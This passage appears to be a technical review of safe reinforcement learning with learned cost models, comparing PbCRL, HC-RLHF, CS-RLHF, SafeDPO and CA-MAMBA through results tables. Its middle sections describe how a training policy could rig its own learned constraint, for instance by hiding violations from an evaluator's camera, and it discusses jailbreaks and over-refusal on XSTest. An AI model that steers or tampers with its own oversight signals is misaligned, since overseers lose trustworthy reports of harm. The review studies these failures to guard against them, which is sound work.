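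On Goal, the variance term sped up learning but barely changed the final cost. Halfway through training, the average true cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, costs were almost identical at 18.5 and 18.4, but the return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without. A weight ten times larger made training unstable and cut the final return to 6.5.

### Matching the rate of violations

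During policy training, PbCRL occasionally collects labels for new episodes, retrains the cost model and adjusts δ. The adjustment tries to minimise

(predicted violation rate − observed violation rate)²,

where the predicted rate is the share of new episodes with a score above zero, and the observed rate is the share that the evaluator marks unsafe. If the model predicts 20% and the evaluator finds 30%, δ should rise.

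This check is useful because it needs no numerical costs. But it corrects only how often the model predicts a violation, and the constraint also depends on how bad the violations are. In the ten-episode example, the predicted and observed rates are both 10%, so δ doesn't change even though the policy is still over budget.

### Results against true costs

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five random seeds per method. A program with access to the true costs supplied the labels. Each method had 20,000 queries, and PbCRL used 18,000 of them before policy training and 2,000 during it. One baseline, PPO-BT, uses the cost loss from Safe RLHF. Each cell gives the average return, then the average true cost.

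| Task (budget) | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | RLSF | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 | 2,494 / 5.58 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 | 2,807 / 4.91 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 | 5,948 / 5.89 |
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
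| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 9.01 / 50.78 |

PbCRL's average cost was within budget on every task, while PPO-BT exceeded it on five of the six. PPO-BT's overshoot was largest in the three navigation tasks, at 20% to 35%. PbCRL lost little return on Goal and Button, but on Push its return was a third lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

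PPO-BT's constraint violations would have been hard to spot in its training log. Its average score was 0.12 on Goal and −0.51 on Button, both close to the limit of zero, although the true costs were far over budget. On Button, its cost model also classified 82% of episodes correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL's. Push is less clear. PPO-BT's average score there was still 1.62, so the policy had not met even the learned constraint, and part of the overshoot may come from the optimiser.

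RLSF made the opposite error and overestimated cost. On Goal, it predicted an average cost of 89.52 when the true cost was 8.20, below the budget of 20. Li and colleagues attribute this to labels that cover whole episodes. Chirra and colleagues avoided such labels on Goal and Push, so the comparison doesn't show how RLSF performs under the conditions it needs.

To test the explanation about tails, Li and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's cost distribution and the true one. This distance is larger when one distribution has to move further to match the other. PbCRL had the smallest distance on all three navigation tasks. On Goal, it was 16.8, compared with 42.7 for PPO-BT. In a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. PPO-BT still exceeded the budget there while PbCRL met it, so the shape of the distribution can't be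 the whole explanation.

### A dead zone or a stricter budget

The size of the dead zone had a large effect:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: true cost (budget 20) | 28.05 | 27.46 | 18.50 | 16.49 |
| Goal: return | 24.55 | 24.79 | 23.41 | 22.51 |
| Goal: Wasserstein distance | 38.9 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 29.1 |
| Goal: classifier accuracy | 84% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| Push: true cost (budget 35) | 42.50 | 40.26 | 34.86 | 30.91 |
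| Push: return | 4.15 | 3.81 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| Push: Wasserstein distance | 36.1 | 35.8 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
| Push: classifier accuracy | 83% | 85% | 86% | 86% |

True cost falls steadily as δ rises, much as it would under a tighter budget. Accuracy doesn't identify the best value, since it was highest on Goal at δ = 2, where the policy was more cautious than necessary. Li and colleagues could tell that δ = 1 was the best of the four values because they had the true costs. A designer without those costs would have to rely on the violation-rate rule. It's unclear how well that rule recovers from a bad starting value, or whether δ kept adapting in the runs that started from other values.

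An alternative is to keep the preference model unchanged and use a stricter budget. Li and colleagues trained PPO-BT on Goal with targets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but they report a worse trade-off between return and cost than with PbCRL. They also argue that a designer can't lower a limit that exists only in the evaluator's labels.

That objection seems too strong. The designer can lower the limit on the model's own score from 0 to a negative number, as Dai and colleagues did with −3. It is hard to know how far to lower it, but choosing δ is hard for the same reason. The better argument for PbCRL is the trade-off, because moving the limit shifts all scores equally, while the dead zone changes the scores of unsafe episodes relative to safe ones.

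Li and colleagues also gave all six tasks the same budget of 20. PPO-BT exceeded it on every task, while PbCRL exceeded it on two, with costs of 20.25 and 20.66. The budget was too tight for Push and Button, where returns collapsed even when PPO-Lagrangian used the true cost, so those two tasks provide little evidence about the cost models.

### When evaluators make mistakes

PbCRL assumes that human feedback is consistent, and Li and colleagues name this as a limitation. They measured how errors in the preference labels change the learned costs, again using the Wasserstein distance:

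| Wrong labels | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, PPO-BT | Blocked road, PbCRL | Blocked road, PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL kept its lead up to 10% label noise and lost it at 30%. With 10% of labels wrong, however, its distance of 36.8 was not far below PPO-BT's with perfect labels, and PPO-BT's policy exceeded the budget by a third. On the driving task, the dead zone made almost no difference at noise levels up to 10%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because lanes and safe distances constrain the costs more tightly there.

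Random errors flatten the tail further. If evaluators compare the same two episodes many times and make a mistake 10% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, no matter how much worse one episode was. At 30%, the difference shrinks to 0.85. These tests measure only the cost model, so they don't show how much noise PbCRL can tolerate before its policies exceed the budget.

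### A small test on a language model

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on the human labels from Safe RLHF. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the model's answers against those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| | PPO on reward alone | RLSF | Safe RLHF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness wins | 72.5% | 60.4% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Harmlessness wins | 60.7% | 54.2% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
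| Average reward | 2.78 | 1.31 | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Average cost | −0.57 | 1.10 | −2.97 | −3.03 |

PbCRL's win rate in the harmlessness comparisons was 5.6 percentage points higher than Safe RLHF's, at almost the same average cost. This is consistent with PbCRL's cost model capturing harm better, but there is no true cost to check it against.

The PPO result casts some doubt on the comparison. PPO was trained on reward alone but ended with less reward than Safe RLHF and PbCRL, which also had to limit cost. Li and colleagues explain that helpful answers also tend to be harmless, so the two aims support each other. That could explain why PPO's answers became safer, but a method that maximises only reward should reach at least as much reward as the others. The PPO run may have been poorly tuned or too short.

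### Freezing and updating on the same tasks

The test of freezing used Goal and Push. In one version, the cost model stayed as it was after the initial training. In the other, it received occasional updates from new labels. The figures are averages with the reported spread:

| | Goal (budget 20): return | Goal: true cost | Push (budget 35): return | Push: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cost model | 24.79 ± 1.75 | 22.70 ± 0.84 | 3.77 ± 0.67 | 37.48 ± 5.00 |
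| Updated cost model | 23.41 ± 1.08 | 18.50 ± 2.03 | 3.20 ± 0.38 | 34.86 ± 3.13 |
| True cost, no cost model | 23.50 ± 1.14 | 20.70 ± 1.91 | 4.77 ± 0.67 | 36.17 ± 5.00 |

Updating the cost model brought the average cost within budget on both tasks, but only the result on Goal is convincing. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, the difference in average cost between the frozen and updated models is 4.2 on Goal, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 6.7. On Push it is 2.6, with an interval of about −4 to 9, so updating may have had no effect there. The frozen model's spreads on Push, 0.67 and 5.00, are the same as those for training on the true cost. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the interval for Push is wrong.

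Updating also reduced the average return on both tasks, as expected with a stricter cost model. Freezing probably doesn't explain all of the frozen model's overshoot, since PPO-Lagrangian also went slightly over budget with the true cost. Training with the frozen model led to a cost about 2 units higher than that baseline on Goal and 1.3 higher on Push.

The updated version differed from the frozen one in its retrained parameters, its extra labels and its changing δ. A useful control would keep the model frozen and use the 2,000 new labels only to adjust the limit on its score. If that lowered the cost on Goal to 20, the frozen model's ranking would be good enough and only its zero point would need correcting.

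The frozen model also benefited from its training episodes, which came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent that had learned from the true cost. Many of those episodes probably had costs near the budget, as the final policy's episodes would. A designer who needs a learned cost has no such agent, and a cost model trained on episodes from an unconstrained policy might be much less accurate by the end of the new policy's training.

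### How an agent can steer what it learns about its goal

Updating the cost model gives the policy some influence over its own constraint, because the policy's behaviour determines which episodes the evaluator sees. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for an agent that learns its reward while trying to maximise it.

In the main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest score on whichever goal it adopts will ask the mother.

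Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to learn. They call the process uninfluenceable if the reward function it learns depends only on facts about the world that the agent is discovering. For example, if an agent learns its reward function by asking one of two parents, and both are sure to agree, asking either one reveals an answer that already exists.

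A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, there is some way to reassign the reward functions so that the best strategy is certain to do worse than another strategy on all of them.

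Another experiment trained agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. While the career was still undecided, it counted half the banker's reward, for a total of 4.9. Under the correct goal it scored −0.1, while an agent that couldn't influence the goal scored 0.9.

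A policy could influence a learned cost by avoiding situations where the evaluator would discover a hazard, or by hiding violations from the camera. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They compare telling an agent to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to maximise the reward somebody will write there in an hour. The agent can tamper only with the second reward. Freezing the cost model before the policy acts removes the policy's influence over what the model learns.

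### Whether policy gradients reward steering

The agents on the grid learned to steer because each episode included both the question and its consequences. PbCRL works differently. Let θ be the policy's parameters, ψ the cost model's parameters, and J the predicted cost. If the cost model's updates depend on the policy, the full effect of a change in the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ψ)(dψ/dθ).

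The first term is the effect of behaving differently under the current cost model, and the second is the effect of changing the cost model through the labels. PPO-Lagrangian estimates only the first. It calculates each action's advantage from the current scores, so an action that leads to a more lenient cost model ten updates later gets no credit for that change.

Li and colleagues' proof that PbCRL converges also leaves out the second term, although it lets the cost model converge to a point that depends on the policy. The proof assumes that the cost model learns much faster than the policy, but in practice the cost model stays fixed between occasional updates. Even when its assumptions hold, the proof covers only the learned constraint, so the policy may still violate the true one.

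Armstrong and colleagues' result therefore doesn't carry over directly to PbCRL. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment that supports this distinction and shows how it can fail. A learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number made the first easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. They often began to do so when the experiment added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best.

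Choosing among finished policies can create the same incentive. Suppose a designer trains ten policies, each with its own updated cost model, and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. If two policies have a true cost of 25 but one cost model has come to underestimate cost and predicts 19, the designer will prefer that model's policy. The selection rewards the underestimate even though no policy gradient did. Scoring all ten policies with the same cost model would avoid this, provided that none of the policies had influenced that model's labels.

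Krueger and colleagues tested another remedy: moving learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from changes they caused. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. They also found that Q-learning, which Armstrong and colleagues used, sometimes acted on such incentives without any outer selection. A robot that learns continuously would call for similar caution, because its cost critic could learn to associate certain actions with the lower scores that follow an update.

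Updating the cost model can also increase harm when the policy has no incentive to steer the updates. Suppose a cost model correctly penalises a car for passing too close to cyclists, but the evaluator's video rarely shows the cyclists. The evaluator marks those episodes safe, and training on these labels lowers the model's predicted cost for close passes. The policy then makes more close passes, which produce more episodes with the same wrong label. Policy gradients can drive this loop without any foresight. In this case, freezing the cost model would have been safer.

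### Labels that the policy cannot influence

Where labels come from matters as much as whether the model is frozen. Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can still affect what people say, but this no longer changes the goal it should pursue. For a cost model, the nearest equivalent is to keep collecting labels on episodes from a fixed reference policy. This prevents the current policy from steering the labels but loses much of the benefit of updating, because the reference policy may never produce the new violations that the current policy has found.

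*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) offers a way to keep the labels relevant. The agent samples one action to carry out and a separate action for the evaluator to judge. If the executed action corrupts the evaluator's judgement, the distorted rating applies to the other action, so training doesn't systematically reinforce the corrupting action. With a cost model, the designer could save copies of the current policy, run them in a separate simulator, and choose episodes for labelling at random. The labels would then cover new behaviour, and the policy's actions during training couldn't affect the evaluator or the choice of episodes.

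This protects against tampering but not against blind spots. In the cycling example, an evaluator with the same video would miss the same close passes in the separate simulator, so independent labels would need other information, such as the recorded distance to each cyclist. Scoring the same episodes with the updated model and a frozen copy of the original cost model could help decide which episodes to label this way. If the frozen copy scores an episode as unsafe and the updated model scores it as safe, the update has either corrected a false alarm or missed a violation that the original model caught, and a second evaluator with better data could tell which.

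## Two repairs to Safe RLHF, a held-out safety test and a fixed penalty

Better labels can make a cost constraint more trustworthy, but two follow-ups to Safe RLHF mainly change other parts of the method. HC-RLHF adds a statistical test at the end of training, and CS-RLHF replaces the cost model and the adaptive multiplier.

### Testing the finished policy on new prompts

Safe RLHF checks the budget on the same batches that it uses for training. A policy can therefore meet the limit partly by luck, and its average cost on other prompts may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which works as follows:

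1. The program splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. It trains the policy on the training set, under a cost constraint that is deliberately stricter than the real one.
3. The finished policy answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The program calculates an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designer can go back to an earlier model.

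The bound in step 4 is

U = c̄ + t·s/√m,

where c̄ is the average cost on the safety set, s is the standard deviation, m is the number of prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of returning a policy that is over the limit. For δ = 5% and a large safety set, t is about 1.65.

Suppose the limit is 0 and a policy averages −0.1 on 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. The bound is −0.1 + 1.65/√1,000, or about −0.05, so the policy passes. With the same average on only 250 prompts, the bound is just above 0 and the policy fails.

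This formula assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. Chittepu and colleagues also describe an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the scores lie in a known range but makes the test much harder to pass. If scores can run from −10 to 10, the policy in the example gets a bound of about 0.67 and would need roughly 60,000 prompts to pass.

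The stricter constraint in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass the test. It requires

c̄ + K·s ≤ limit,

where K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues inflate K because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same data, so some will look safe by chance. The inflation is large. With their settings and a batch of 128 answers, K would be about 0.5, so the average has to be half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test, with 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. In practice, then, HC-RLHF is a lot like Safe RLHF with a lower budget, plus a test that the policy should pass easily.

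The standard deviation in the constraint also changes which answers training favours. At K = 0.5, once an answer's cost is more than two standard deviations below average, lowering it further increases the penalty because it widens the spread. This slightly weakens the incentive to offset harmful answers by making safe ones even safer.

### What the guarantee covers

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF returns a policy over the limit with probability at most δ, but they define "over the limit" by the learned cost model's average score. The guarantee therefore covers sampling error, the difference between the average on the safety set and the average over all prompts of the same kind, but not the cost model's errors. If the model underestimates the average cost by 0.2, the policy in the example has a true average cost of +0.1, and a larger safety set only makes that policy more certain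 to pass.

The choice of cost model makes this worse. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on harmlessness rankings alone and leave out the part of Safe RLHF's loss that uses safe and unsafe labels. Without those labels, the scores have no fixed zero point, so passing a limit of 0 has no definite meaning.

The test also checks the average cost, as Safe RLHF does. If the scores in the example are normally distributed, the policy passes even though 46% of its answers have a cost above 0.

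δ bounds the chance that the whole procedure passes a policy that is over the limit, not the chance that a policy is over the limit once it has passed. Suppose training always produces policies slightly over the limit. With δ = 10%, nearly 10% of them pass, as the theorem allows, and every policy that passes is over the limit. Retrying after a failure makes it more likely that such a policy eventually passes. If a designer tests ten of them, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is close to 65%.

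Finally, the proof assumes that the prompts users send resemble those in the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

The same kind of test would be much more informative with human labels in place of predicted costs. If people checked answers to 1,000 held-out prompts and found none harmful, the designer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of answers to such prompts are harmful. This bound would account for the cost model's errors, but not for the labelers' mistakes. Training a cost model takes far more than a thousand labels.

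### How HC-RLHF performed

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times with δ = 10%. All 30 policies passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, so the result barely supports the 10% target. Because the test never rejected a policy, the experiment doesn't show that the test catches bad ones. The experiment also used the same cost model to determine which policies counted as failures.

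A second experiment lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12 and trained one policy per method at each step. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. HC-RLHF trains with a wide margin, so one would expect it to do better here.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. With Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons on harmlessness and lost 29, and it won 55 on helpfulness and lost 30. The results with Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, since a stricter cost constraint should normally reduce helpfulness. HC-RLHF trains with a version of REINFORCE that needs no critic, so if the Safe RLHF baseline used PPO as usual, the change of algorithm could explain some of the gain. A useful control would be to train with HC-RLHF's algorithm under the ordinary constraint with a lower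 cost budget.

### Harmless answers that sound dangerous

A confidence bound is no more reliable than the cost model behind it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model is badly flawed, for two reasons.

First, ranking two harmless answers means counting one of them as worse. Pandit and colleagues give an example in which two answers are both labelled safe and the safer one scores −0.9. They calculate that with five or more answers per prompt, the rankings push the other answer's score above 0, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels.

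This calculation doesn't match Safe RLHF's loss, in which every comparison includes the labels of both its answers, so the labels gain weight as fast as the rankings do. With the correct count, the best score for the second answer is −0.45, halfway between the first answer's score and 0, however many times the comparison appears. A second example in the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a correctly ordered pair, but it puts the safe answer in the place meant for the more harmful one. With the answers in the right places, the loss is about 0.44. The complaint does apply to a cost model trained on rankings alone, such as the one in HC-RLHF.

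The second objection is that the cost model scores answers by their alarming words rather than their meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also flagged an explanation of how forensic laboratories detect poison, and a refusal to help with social engineering that called the practice "dangerous and unethical".

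These are clearly false alarms, but that doesn't prove individual words caused them. A better test would be to change the words while keeping the meaning, or the reverse, and compare the scores.

### A classifier trained on safety labels

CS-RLHF replaces this cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned the top six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that already had some safety training, on 2,500 labelled answers. The data included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and many harmless answers with alarming words. Annotators marked an answer unsafe if it contained information that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's stated purpose.

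To compare the training methods on equal data, they also trained the classifier on Safe RLHF's own training set and tested both models on 1,000 labelled answers:

| | Safe RLHF's cost model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, out of 466 safe answers | 422 | 22 |
| Missed violations, out of 534 unsafe answers | 0 | 8 |

The classifier looks far better, but the figures for Safe RLHF's cost model are suspicious. They amount to 58% accuracy, while Dai and colleagues reported 85–96% for theirs. In another test, the cost model accepted only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy, whereas Peng and colleagues found it accepted about 91% on their prompts. Different prompts may explain some of this, but a cut-off that is too low would also produce this pattern of many false alarms and no missed violations. Testing both models at a range of cut-offs would show whether Safe RLHF's model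 ranks answers worse or its cut-off of zero is just in the wrong place.

Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. On answers from the CS-RLHF policy, the classifier scored 0.96 and Safe RLHF's cost model 0.32. Human judges scored 0.92, lower than the classifier. The measure seems to count how many answers each judge accepts as appropriate. If so, a model that accepted every answer would get a perfect score.

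A classifier that raises fewer false alarms can also miss more violations. When the CS-RLHF policy answered 1,000 prompts, its own classifier accepted 898 answers, 56 of which human experts judged harmful. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 13 harmful answers from the same set, but it also rejected most of the harmless ones.

### A penalty that switches on above the limit

CS-RLHF also removes the adaptive multiplier. It trains the policy to maximise

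J_R − λ max(J_C − d, 0),

with λ fixed, usually at 20. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit d and grows in proportion to any excess.

The new penalty solves the toy problem with one risky and one safe action, where no ordinary fixed weight on cost made the policy take the risk at the permitted rate of 10%. With λ = 20, the objective rises by 1 per unit of risk until the policy takes the risky action 10% of the time, then falls by 19 per unit, so the best policy takes the risk at exactly that rate. Any λ above the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is 1 here, gives the same answer. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty because a large enough finite weight solves the original constrained problem exactly.

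Designers rarely know how large the penalty weight λ must be, but Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result that doesn't require knowing the multiplier. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. (They also state the result for negative rewards, but the proof then needs twice the weight.) With rewards of up to 10 and λ = 20, the bound allows an excess of 0.5, half the range of the classifier's scores. Like the HC-RLHF guarantee, this bound applies to the learned cost. It also assumes that training finds the best policy.

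In practice, the program turns the penalty on or off according to the average cost of each small batch. A policy that is within the limit overall will sometimes exceed it in a batch by chance, and the penalty then applies at its full weight of 20. This makes training more cautious than the theory implies.

It is also unclear whether the penalty ever switched off in the experiments. The published settings give the limit as −0.4 or −0.5, but the classifier outputs a probability, which can't be negative. If the limits are meant literally, every policy exceeds them, and the method reduces to PPO with a constant weight of 20 on cost. If the minus sign is only notation and the limit is 0.5, the constraint would allow half of all answers to be certainly harmful.

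One experiment fits the literal reading. When Pandit and colleagues raised λ to 30, all the answers moved into the safe region but helpfulness dropped sharply. Under an exact penalty, raising a weight that is already large enough shouldn't change the best policy. A penalty that is always on would cause such a drop, although noisy batches could contribute. Either way, the designer still has to tune λ, which Pandit and colleagues list as a limitation.

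### Separating the cost model from the penalty

CS-RLHF changes two things, so comparing it only with Safe RLHF can't show which change matters. The 2026 version of the paper trains a policy with each combination of the two changes. Human evaluators judged the answers on the researchers' own prompts and on 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
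|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the penalty alone raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points, the classifier alone by 14, and the two together by 34.5. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, ranked the four policies in the same order. This is good evidence that both changes help and work best together.

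The extra gain from combining them may come largely from a difference in scale, since the classifier's scores span a much narrower range than those of Safe RLHF's cost model. If the adaptive multiplier kept settings chosen for the larger scores, the classifier's penalty would have had little effect on the policy, and a fixed weight of 20 would correct that. Training with the classifier and an adaptive multiplier that starts at 20 would test this.

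Each of the two changes also combines several smaller ones. The new cost model differs in its starting model, data and loss. The new objective gives cost a larger weight, adds a switch at the limit, and drops the division by 1 + λ. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes is responsible for the results. With only one policy per combination, it also doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

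CS-RLHF's advantage is also smaller against a stronger baseline. Over 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred it to Safe RLHF on harmlessness 59% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. By the same measure, they preferred it to SACPO, which was also a baseline in the RePO experiments, 52% of the time. CS-RLHF gave 919 safe answers and SACPO gave 922, but CS-RLHF's safe answers were more often helpful.

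### Doing without a cost model

If safe and unsafe labels carry most of the information, a designer might train the policy on them directly. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers and trains the language model to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to the model it started from. It needs no reward model and samples no new answers during training.

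SafeDPO starts with pairs ranked by helpfulness and applies three rules:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the program discards the pair.

It then trains on the new pairs with DPO, plus an optional margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best policy gives every unsafe answer zero probability. Safe answers can't compensate for harmful ones, because the constraint isn't on an average. But the proof doesn't establish how a model trained on about 27,000 pairs will treat kinds of harm missing from them.

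SafeDPO is much simpler than Safe RLHF. It has no cost model, critics, multiplier or budget, so there is no zero point to calibrate. Five people judged answers to 100 questions and found 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF.

On XSTest, the two methods differed more. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the harmful prompts, while 15.5% of Safe RLHF's answers were harmful. But SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, fully or in part, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. False alarms therefore persist without a cost model, and they are harder to correct because they are part of the policy. With a cost model, an engineer can look at the score of a wrongly refused answer, adjust the cut-off and see what else would change. SafeDPO has no budget to relax, and changing its margin hardly affected its safety rate in the experiments.

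Swapping pairs also deliberately contaminates the reward, since it uses the safety labels to change the helpfulness labels. If an annotator wrongly marks a helpful answer unsafe, the policy learns to prefer the less helpful one. The original labels still record both judgements, but the trained policy gives no separate estimate of helpfulness or safety.

Kim and colleagues still needed learned models to score their policies, and they first used released models that closely resemble the ones Safe RLHF trains against. On these, Safe RLHF looked far better than SafeDPO. It scored 10 for helpfulness against SafeDPO's 1.3, and its average cost was −11.8 against −7.7. The advantage disappeared when other scoring models or GPT judged the policies. HC-RLHF's safety test reuses the training cost model, so its results could be distorted in the same way.

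A separate cost model is also reusable. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model frozen and use reward and cost models to choose among several sampled answers. They pick the answer with the highest r − λc, using a small set of prompts to find the λ at which average cost just meets the budget. If the budget changes, they only have to repeat this search, while SafeDPO would need new training. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless according to the scoring models, though Safe RLHF did better than both. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with λ, so adjusting it may matter less to users than the scores suggest.

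A designer could also combine the two approaches: train the policy with SafeDPO, train a cost model on separate labels, and use the cost model only to audit the finished policy. Because the policy would never have trained against the cost model, it would have had less opportunity to learn the violations that the model misses.

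## Multi-agent training in a learned simulator that can miss a hazard

The standard optimiser uses the learned cost twice, once to compare actions and once to check the budget. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, keep the first use and replace the second with measurements. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents, such as the units on one side of a battle or two controllers that share one robot's joints. The agents practise mostly in a world model, a learned simulator of their environment, because real practice is slow and can cause the harm that the constraint should limit. (In the experiments, the "real" environments are themselves computer simulations.)

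### Predicted costs for the policy, measured costs for the multiplier

Training repeats four steps:

1. The team completes an episode in the real environment, and the program records what happened, including the cost.
2. The program updates the world model on recorded episodes. The model learns to predict the next state, the reward and each agent's cost.
3. With the world model frozen, the agents practise on short imagined sequences that start from recorded states and include 14 steps with predicted costs. PPO updates the policy on A_R − λA_C, using only predicted rewards and costs.
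4. The measured cost C of the real episode updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)).

Steps 3 and 4 run four times per real episode, so the cost predictor is frozen only for short periods and keeps learning from the policy's latest behaviour. The agents share one λ because the constraint applies to their average cost.

In earlier work on single agents, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the multiplier λ using imagined cost when the policy trains in imagination and measured cost when the agent plans its actions as it goes. Shmueli and Shperberg chose measured cost because imagined cost tends to be too low. Imagined cost was lower than measured cost in 17 of the 18 runs where they compared the two. In a battle between two teams of eight marines, the average over 14 steps was 0.73 for imagined cost and 1.08 for measured cost.

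Updating the multiplier from these low predictions would allow too much harm, as in the earlier toy problem. If measured cost is used instead, the multiplier keeps rising until the real cost is within the budget.

On recorded states from the marine battle, the cost predictor's average error was below 1% of the real cost. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the rest of the world model, which predicted futures that were too mild. Testing only the cost predictor on real data would not have revealed this problem.

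Both benchmarks compute the true cost exactly. Where only people can judge harm, they would have to label real episodes to supply the measured cost. But the multiplier depends only on the average cost, so labeling a random sample of whole episodes could be enough if each label records how much harm the episode caused.

### A hazard with a predicted cost of zero

Measured costs can't correct every error. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost model has no data on the unsafe event and predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

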